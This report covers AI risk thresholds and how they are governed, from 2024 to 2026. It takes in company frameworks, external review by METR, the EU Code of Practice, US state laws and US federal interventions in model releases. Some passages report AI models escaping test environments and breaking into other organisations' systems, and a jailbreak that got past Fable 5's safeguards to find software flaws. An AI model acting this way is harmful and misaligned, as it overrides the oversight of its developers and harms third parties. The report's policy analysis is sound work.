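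METR also studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported this estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems). METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the study that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold.

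Five days after METR published, Anthropic told the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the disclosure, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.

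Zinner observes that both statements can be true, but together they make it unclear when outside review is required. Anthropic must obtain a review when a report covers a model that the company concludes has crossed the threshold, but its November finding concerned the company's general progress. On a strict reading, one could argue that no model has yet triggered the requirement, or on a looser reading, that it now applies to any heavily redacted report.

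METR's work also shows how redaction limits a review. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published, though METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. The published version left out some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder for others to check, but defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors to speed up too. The public therefore has to trust METR, which was working with access that Anthropic had granted.

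Anthropic has since agreed to narrower powers of redaction in a separate arrangement with METR. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees get access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors, excluding material such as user data and details of model architecture. METR can publish its analysis, and Anthropic can ask it to remove only information in categories fixed beforehand. This is closer to the external auditing that companies accepted under the White House accord. METR can better assess the risk and the company's conduct, but it has no say in how much risk Anthropic may accept.

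### Trust, honesty and the missing pause

GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund reacted badly to version 3 at first but later viewed it more positively. They worried that without the pause commitment, Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown the world that a leading company took the danger seriously, and they doubted that a report admitting high risk would do the same. Other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now weaken them without adding anything to compensate.

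Comparing the decision with the alternatives changed Williams and Freund's minds. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, or kept it and later used its escape clause, which would have rewarded it for understating its share of the risk. Williams and Freund preferred a company that openly drops a promise it would not keep. They valued the risk reports, particularly because they cover unreleased models, and noted that Anthropic had not weakened any protection already in place. But they objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They argued that if the obstacle was a lack of suitable reviewers, Anthropic could do more to help create some, for instance by committing to work with them.

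Critics also said that if, as Anthropic argued, only common rules can solve this collective-action problem, the company should campaign harder for them. In October 2026, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin made a sharper version of this criticism, which Mowshowitz summarises in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin cited the loss of the unilateral commitments and a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. He thought the bill would override parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged the company, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

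In November, Anthropic again delayed a model though no rule required it to, postponing the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January, while it improved security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company had raised the standard it required before training. The delay is evidence against the fear that Anthropic would never slow down without a formal commitment, but six weeks is short, and Anthropic chose both the standard and the timing.

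In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risks of AI depend on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. The essay announced the delay and proposed a law under which government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models. Regulators could block a model's release, or even its training and use inside the company, if they judged the risk unacceptable.

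## Governments seek shared thresholds and pass disclosure laws, 2024 to 2026

The day after sixteen companies made their promises at Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union agreed in the Seoul Ministerial Statement to work out together when the risks from a frontier model become severe. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they aimed to draw up proposals with companies, academics and civil society in time for the next summit, in France in February 2025.

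Five of the Seoul companies' six home governments signed: the United States, Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. China, the sixth, took part in the summit but did not sign. The companies had promised to respect agreements that their home governments joined, so a shared threshold would have applied to fifteen of the sixteen companies, all except China's Zhipu.ai.

The governments named two capabilities of AI models that could pose severe risks. One is giving non-state groups meaningful help to make, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or making copies of themselves. The governments did not specify how much help is "meaningful", or what probability of disaster would be too high.

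Even a successful agreement would have left much of the decision with the companies. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's Technology Secretary, said that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would set the thresholds at which risks become severe. Safeguards can make an otherwise severe risk tolerable. If governments had agreed that a model poses a severe risk once it can guide a novice through making nerve gas, each company would still have decided how reliable its safeguards had to be before release.

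### From Paris to the call for red lines

At the Paris summit, the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD held a session on thresholds. Participants included people from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum, SaferAI and the EU's AI Office. A summary on the OECD's AI website describes an emerging consensus that thresholds are needed for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously. Some participants warned against groupthink and against applying one standard to dangers with very different evidence. For example, cybercrime is an established problem, while autonomous models are new.

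Participants disagreed about whether AI could have numerical limits like those used in aviation and nuclear power. They acknowledged that every threshold involves value judgements and that a number can hide them. For example, a limit of 1 in a million looks like a measurement even though somebody chose it.

The organisers finished with open questions, including how to stop companies from gaming thresholds and what should happen when a model crosses one. The governments had wanted proposals by then, but the organisers described the discussions as the start of the process. International meetings have since turned from safety towards sovereignty, investment and AI adoption, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

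In January 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues found in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that nobody had published an authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds of the kind governments had sought at Seoul. They thought companies' cyber thresholds were typically not based on specific threats, and governments' thresholds were vague.

A common threshold would have to reconcile very different company policies. Amazon's cyber threshold covers a model that gives a moderately skilled attacker substantially more help than publicly available tools do. One test used by Magic, a company that develops AI for coding, is whether a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown software flaws. A model that saved experts money but was too difficult for anyone else to use could cross Magic's threshold but not Amazon's. Cohere, Naver and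 Nvidia acknowledged cyber risks but had not specified any threshold.

In late 2026, the main laws on frontier models, in Europe, California, New York and Illinois, still let each company set its own thresholds.

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It urged governments to reach an international agreement on outright prohibitions by the end of 2026, with effective enforcement. Nobody needs to estimate a small probability to apply a red line, but governments would still have to agree on what to prohibit, and the signatories had no power to make them do so.

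Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content showing people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Legislators decided that these harms were intolerable, but they left much more of that decision to companies for catastrophic risks from frontier models.

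### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act is vague about how to do this (CSET, 2025). In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, to fill in the details. Regulators presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act.

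Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in another way that they comply.

Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company has to decide in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. The Code names four risks that every company must cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the company must:

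- define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, to which it may add other measures, such as risk estimates
- include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached
- describe how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and justify this method
- allow a safety margin for errors, such as tests that underestimate the model or safeguards that people get around.

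Because of the second requirement, a company always has a tier it has not yet reached. It must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far, which gives the AI Office some warning.

In an invented example, a company defines three tiers for cyberattacks. A model reaches the first if it can write simple attack programs, the second if it can break into a typical business unaided, and the third if it can break into a large bank. The company's model is at the second tier, so by including the third, the company meets the requirement to define a tier the model hasn't reached. The company then declares the second tier acceptable as long as its filters block 99% of requests for help with an attack.

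The choice of 99% determines much of the risk that remains. A competitor with the same tiers might choose 90% and let through ten times as many of these requests. Both companies must justify their figures, but the Code does not specify which is high enough. Each company therefore estimates the risk and also proposes how much is acceptable.

Measure 4.2 commits the company to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict, withhold or recall the model.

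CSET considers it critical that companies define their criteria beforehand, so that they cannot adjust their tolerance to suit a particular release. But a company can finalise its first framework as late as two weeks before putting a model on the market, when it may already know most of the test results. It can also revise the framework later if it records what it changed and why.

The Code does not require outside input on the level of risk. A framework must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders, including governments, influence the company's decision to go ahead. As with the Seoul commitments, a company can say that outsiders have no influence.

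Outsiders have a larger part in the other two tasks. The Code suggests interviews, surveys and community consultations to learn about a model's effects, which would help to estimate the risk. Companies must also give independent evaluators access to models after release, unless a model is similar to or safer than one already shown to be safe. Evaluators who find a dangerous flaw can publish the finding, but they have no say in how much risk is acceptable.

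### What the AI Office can question

Each company must send its full framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, within five business days of adopting it. Before a model goes on the market, the company must also submit a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold.

Officials can therefore object that a tier is not measurable, or that a safety margin ignores a known way around the safeguards. They could also object that a tier is not "appropriate", the Code's word. That objection would bring them close to setting the acceptable level themselves, because they would need their own view of how much risk is too much. But the Code contains no figure they could cite, and it lets companies express risk in words such as "moderate". A company and a regulator could agree that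 a risk is moderate and still disagree about whether to accept it.

The public can't easily join the argument, because companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only if a model could pose more risk than others already on the European market. Even then, the summaries need to cover only what helps to assess or reduce that risk. CSET criticises this as a serious limit on outside scrutiny.

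### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, order a company to correct a problem and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned security, independent testing and monitoring models after release. Such requests are legally binding, and the office can carry out its own evaluation if the answers are insufficient.

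In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic later disclosed that its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. On 6 November, the Commission sent both companies further questions about the incidents, including how many there had been and which had occurred in Europe.

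In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained why the Commission was questioning the two companies again. They had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A company that does not know this cannot reliably tell whether it has stayed within any threshold.

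Both companies had replied by 24 November. The Commission planned to open formal investigations in December or January, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. By early December, the Commission had neither announced them nor penalised anyone. The questions known so far concern incidents, risk assessment and safeguards, and none is reported to challenge how much risk a company has chosen to accept.

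It is also unclear how far the Act covers models still in testing. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but will apply them if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On this reading, the office could act after an escape but would have little say in how much risk of an escape a company takes. The Code goes further, because its signatories promise not to continue developing a model whose risks they judge unacceptable.

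The AI Office has few staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists, as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) reports.

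Mistral AI is the only European company among the signatories that Soares names. The EU therefore acts mostly as a foreign government, whose power comes from its large market. CSET thinks companies are unlikely to train separate models for different countries, so European rules could also protect people elsewhere. But President Trump accuses the EU of targeting American companies, and a large fine could lead to a trade dispute.

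### California fines companies for breaking their own rules

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI bill in 2024. The bill would have required outside audits, a way to shut models down in an emergency and clearer legal liability for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In 2025 he signed a less strict compromise, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which relies mainly on disclosure and took effect on 1 January 2026.

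SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strongest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists what the framework must contain, including how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it takes account of national and international standards.

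Legislators defined what counts as a catastrophe. According to CalMatters, an incident qualifies if it kills at least 50 people, involves chemical or biological weapons, or causes more than $1 billion in losses through theft or damage. The law does not set a maximum acceptable probability for such an incident, so each company can choose its own or define its threshold by capabilities without stating a probability.

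The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Violations include failing to publish the required documents and making materially false statements about compliance. A company can also be liable for breaking its own framework, which makes the framework legally binding.

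A company can therefore stay within its own limit while adding more risk than a company that exceeds its limit. Suppose Company A's framework allows a model to add up to 5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage, and its new model adds 4 points. Company B allows only 0.1 points but releases a model that adds 0.2.

*Company A: 4% × $10 billion = $400 million of expected damage a year*

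*Company B: 0.2% × $10 billion = $20 million of expected damage a year*

Company A creates 20 times as much expected damage as Company B but complies with its own framework. Company B has broken its framework and can be fined. Company B could have avoided the fine by copying Company A's threshold, so a company takes on more legal risk by setting a stricter threshold.

Publication is supposed to counteract this, because journalists, customers and legislators could read Company A's framework and object to the 5 points. But they would need a threshold stated clearly enough to compare with others, and the frameworks of 2025 rarely provided one. The $1 million fine is also small, at most 0.2% of the revenue of a company large enough to face the strongest duties.

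California can also rely on older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. If those claims go to judgment, a court will assess OpenAI's conduct by a standard the company did not write, but only after the harm has occurred.

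### New York and Illinois follow

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York enacted its RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026.

New York nearly adopted a different approach. A bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Developers could not have complied just by following their own thresholds, because the state could have argued in court that the risk was unreasonable.

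The law that emerged after negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul is much closer to California's. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* lists the law's main duties as safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, with no such prohibition. Hochul's announcement included two provisions stronger than California's. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, instead of California's usual 15 days, and a new state office will oversee large developers.

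Illinois went further than both states by requiring an independent audit of large developers every year. An auditor could discover that a company had ignored its framework, which is hard to see from outside. But a company that followed a lax framework would do as well in a compliance audit as one that followed a strict framework.

| | EU Code of Practice | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
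| Computing power that brings a model into scope | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Who proposes the acceptable level of risk | Company | Company | Company | Company |
| Who can read the framework | AI Office; public summary in limited cases | Public | Public | Public |
| Yearly outside audit of the company | No | No | No | Yes |

All three state laws apply to any developer whose models are available in the state, so they cover the major companies wherever those are based. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and described the three laws as the beginnings of a de facto national framework. CSIS likewise sees a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. Governments have therefore converged on the use of these frameworks but have not agreed on how much risk the frameworks should allow.

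### The case for disclosure first

Defenders of these laws argue that governments do not yet know enough to choose the right limits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, proposed an approach it called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. Regulating too early may lock in ineffective rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. Officials can then check the companies' claims and use the evidence to write better rules.

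Fast technical change strengthens this argument. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that prescriptive rules cannot keep up with. When the EU passed the Act, for example, only a handful of models exceeded its computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter cited estimates that hundreds would do so within a few years.

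A limit on deaths or damage would not go out of date in this way, because ten deaths are as bad in 2030 as in 2025, however much computers improve. Fast change is therefore a much stronger argument against fixed technical rules than against a publicly chosen risk tolerance. Legislators who set such a tolerance would still have had to work with unreliable risk estimates.

### How California's law is working

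Singer and colleagues published their study in November 2026, a little over a year after SB 53 passed. They regard the law as a critical first step. But many practical choices were still open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. They want California to improve its capacity to test and assess models, make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

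These recommendations concern verification, the weakest part of "trust but verify". *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law provides no systematic way to check that companies keep their commitments, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

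The law's incident-reporting rules also leave gaps in the evidence it is supposed to collect. According to CalMatters, companies generally have to report an incident only if it involves deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe. Campaigners want a lower threshold, so that companies must also report events like the summer's break-ins. Reports of these near misses would help the state learn about weaknesses sooner, before anyone dies.

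Some people who worked on the Carnegie study have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote it, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another co-writer, joined the California office that receives the companies' reports. Such moves are common in a field with few specialists, and the study still recommends more verification, which companies might find inconvenient.

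Better verification would still leave companies to judge how much risk is tolerable. California could confirm every figure in a company's framework and still have no legal basis for rejecting a threshold that most Californians would find reckless. Supporters can reply that disclosure is only the first stage and that voters may demand limits once they see what risks companies accept. That is a reasonable hope, but none of the three state laws sets a date for the government to take over the decision.

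### California considers setting the standard itself

In September 2026, after the break-ins and a public resignation at Anthropic, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules, including some from the bill he had vetoed. Four outside experts advised on the recommendations, which he released on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the main recommendation is for the state to set mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies. Companies would also undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

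Several proposals address the problems with verification. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. The state might also assign auditors to companies, so that auditors would no longer depend for work on the companies they examine. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident.

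Baseline standards would not necessarily settle how much risk is acceptable. If every model had to pass an outside security test, for example, someone would still have to choose the pass mark. Another recommendation would give the state a more direct say by letting it cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI, even if a company's own framework permitted that use. All of this needs new legislation, and California's legislators return on 7 December.

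## The United States government intervenes in model releases, April to August 2026

The European Code and the state laws leave the acceptable level of risk to companies. In 2026 the US government, the home government of most of the companies that signed at Seoul, began to influence that level directly, one model at a time. Congress had passed no law for this purpose. Officials used private requests, an executive order and an export-control letter that led Anthropic to shut down two models for nineteen days.

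### Anthropic withholds Mythos

Anthropic imposed the first restriction itself. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company said in its *System Card* (2026) that it would not release the model generally, largely because of these abilities. It offered access to organisations that maintain important software, for cyber defence only, through Project Glasswing.

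Anthropic said in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold Mythos from general release, because it judged the model's catastrophic risks under that policy to be low. It withheld the model on a separate judgement about hacking, for which it had no published criterion, so outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the policy.

White House officials told Anthropic that they objected to its plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. They cited security and computing capacity. The concern about capacity is about who gets a scarce service, not how much danger the public should bear.

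### Whose limits bind the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits the company had set on the use of its technology. According to ASIS International's *Legal Report*, Anthropic's 2024 contract, renewed in 2025, ruled out use for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued new terms for the department's AI contracts, and the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic kept both restrictions. By early March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

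The Pentagon argued that the military could not rely on a supplier that might withdraw its product at any time because of "ideological" views on safety. Anthropic replied that it cannot control its models once the military runs them in classified settings. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes both positions. When an appeals court let the designation stand for now, Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote in a post that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

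In late August, a federal judge ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against it for public criticism. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal was expected. A second designation, under a different statute, was still before the appeals court.

This case concerned what a customer may do with a model, not whether the model is safe enough to release. The government claimed the authority to decide both kinds of dispute, but it wanted fewer restrictions than Anthropic did on military use and more on who else could have Mythos. A home government that can overrule a company will therefore not always use that power to make the limit stricter.

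### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order gives it 30 (BGR, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*).

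Commentators often describe the work as led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. In the text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency share the task, but the NSA's director decides which models the arrangement covers. It has four steps:

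1. The agencies develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

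Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public might wait longer. News reports often describe them instead as the period before a public release.

Steps two to four are voluntary, and the order's section on frontier models cannot be read as authority to require a licence to develop or release them. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to gaps that could result if major developers decline to take part, if the agencies define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The threshold also concerns only hacking, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

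The NSA's threshold is based on capability, and crossing it triggers only an examination. The order sets no level of risk at which the government would object to a release, and no procedure for objecting. Ten days later, officials used a different law to stop a release.

### The June export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private groups helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total.

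At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

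Anthropic wrote that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

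Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. The argument is that Fable adds no marginal risk here, because an attacker gains nothing by tricking it into work that a freely available model will do.

A defender of the order could reply that the bypass was a warning, because Fable had the abilities of Mythos behind its safeguards and the next bypass might unlock them. Anthropic itself thought that someone would probably eventually find a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. So the government and Anthropic may have disagreed about how likely a serious bypass was, or about how much of that risk to accept. Outsiders could not tell which, because the government did not publish its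 reasons.

Anthropic complied but objected that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases if applied as a general standard. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The legal basis was shaky. Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs an export licence. He relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner. His department had advised companies for years that letting a foreigner use cloud software is not an export, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. A person who sends Fable a question never receives the model or its code. The Harvard Law Review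 essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls treating the reply as a transfer of technology "a considerable stretch", but allows that the government could point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a huge number of Fable's answers.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Anthropic had legal arguments but negotiated instead. The order took effect immediately, and a court might well have taken longer to rule than the nineteen days the shutdown lasted.

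Members of Congress did not know the standard either. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, and what would have to change before he lifted the controls.

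### What Anthropic had to show

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to the letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, and access returned on 1 July. Lutnick explained publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

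In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

Whether 99% is enough depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, and the attempts are independent, then over 100 attempts:

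*chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%*

Anthropic also monitors for repeated misuse, and it expects that any output that gets past its defences will not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Someone in the government must have found the remaining risk acceptable, but no official has published the standard Fable had to meet or explained why it failed on 12 June and passed on 30 June.

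The most detailed official account came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, testified to a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting on a phone call. He said the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Other departments had not reviewed the letter, because letters of this kind do not need their review. When asked who had done the evaluation, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models.

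But according to Anthropic, researchers at the same centre had tested both Fable's old safeguards and the new ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true, since strong safeguards may still leave more risk than an official is willing to accept. If so, the letter was mainly a decision about risk tolerance, and the officials who made it never stated what their tolerance was.

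Anthropic concluded that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a bypass, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The companies would score each bypass on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first measure. Such a scale would help officials and companies agree on how bad a bypass is, but they would still have to choose the score at which a model comes off the market.

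Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

### OpenAI's limited release

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A person familiar with the request explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability. No official publicly gave a more exact criterion.

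OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 organisations, the number given in *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The administration approved customers case by case, and its criteria were unclear (TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*).

Under OpenAI's own rules, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, had not reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. The government therefore asked for more caution than the company's threshold required. However, OpenAI did not rely on that threshold alone. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that test results cannot capture every way people may use a model, and gave this as one reason for releasing the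 model in stages.

The company said it cooperated voluntarily but did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", arguing that it keeps good tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The wider release followed on 9 July.

The request to OpenAI was voluntary only in a limited sense. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned in his July testimony that his bureau could restrict a model's distribution if its developer bypassed the route in the executive order, and that companies now knew this.

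### The framework stays unpublished

The executive order gave the agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. A White House official told Axios that they met the deadline, but the administration did not plan to publish the framework (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The order classifies the testing process but not the framework, though the official said that not everything unclassified should be "broadcast" to everyone.

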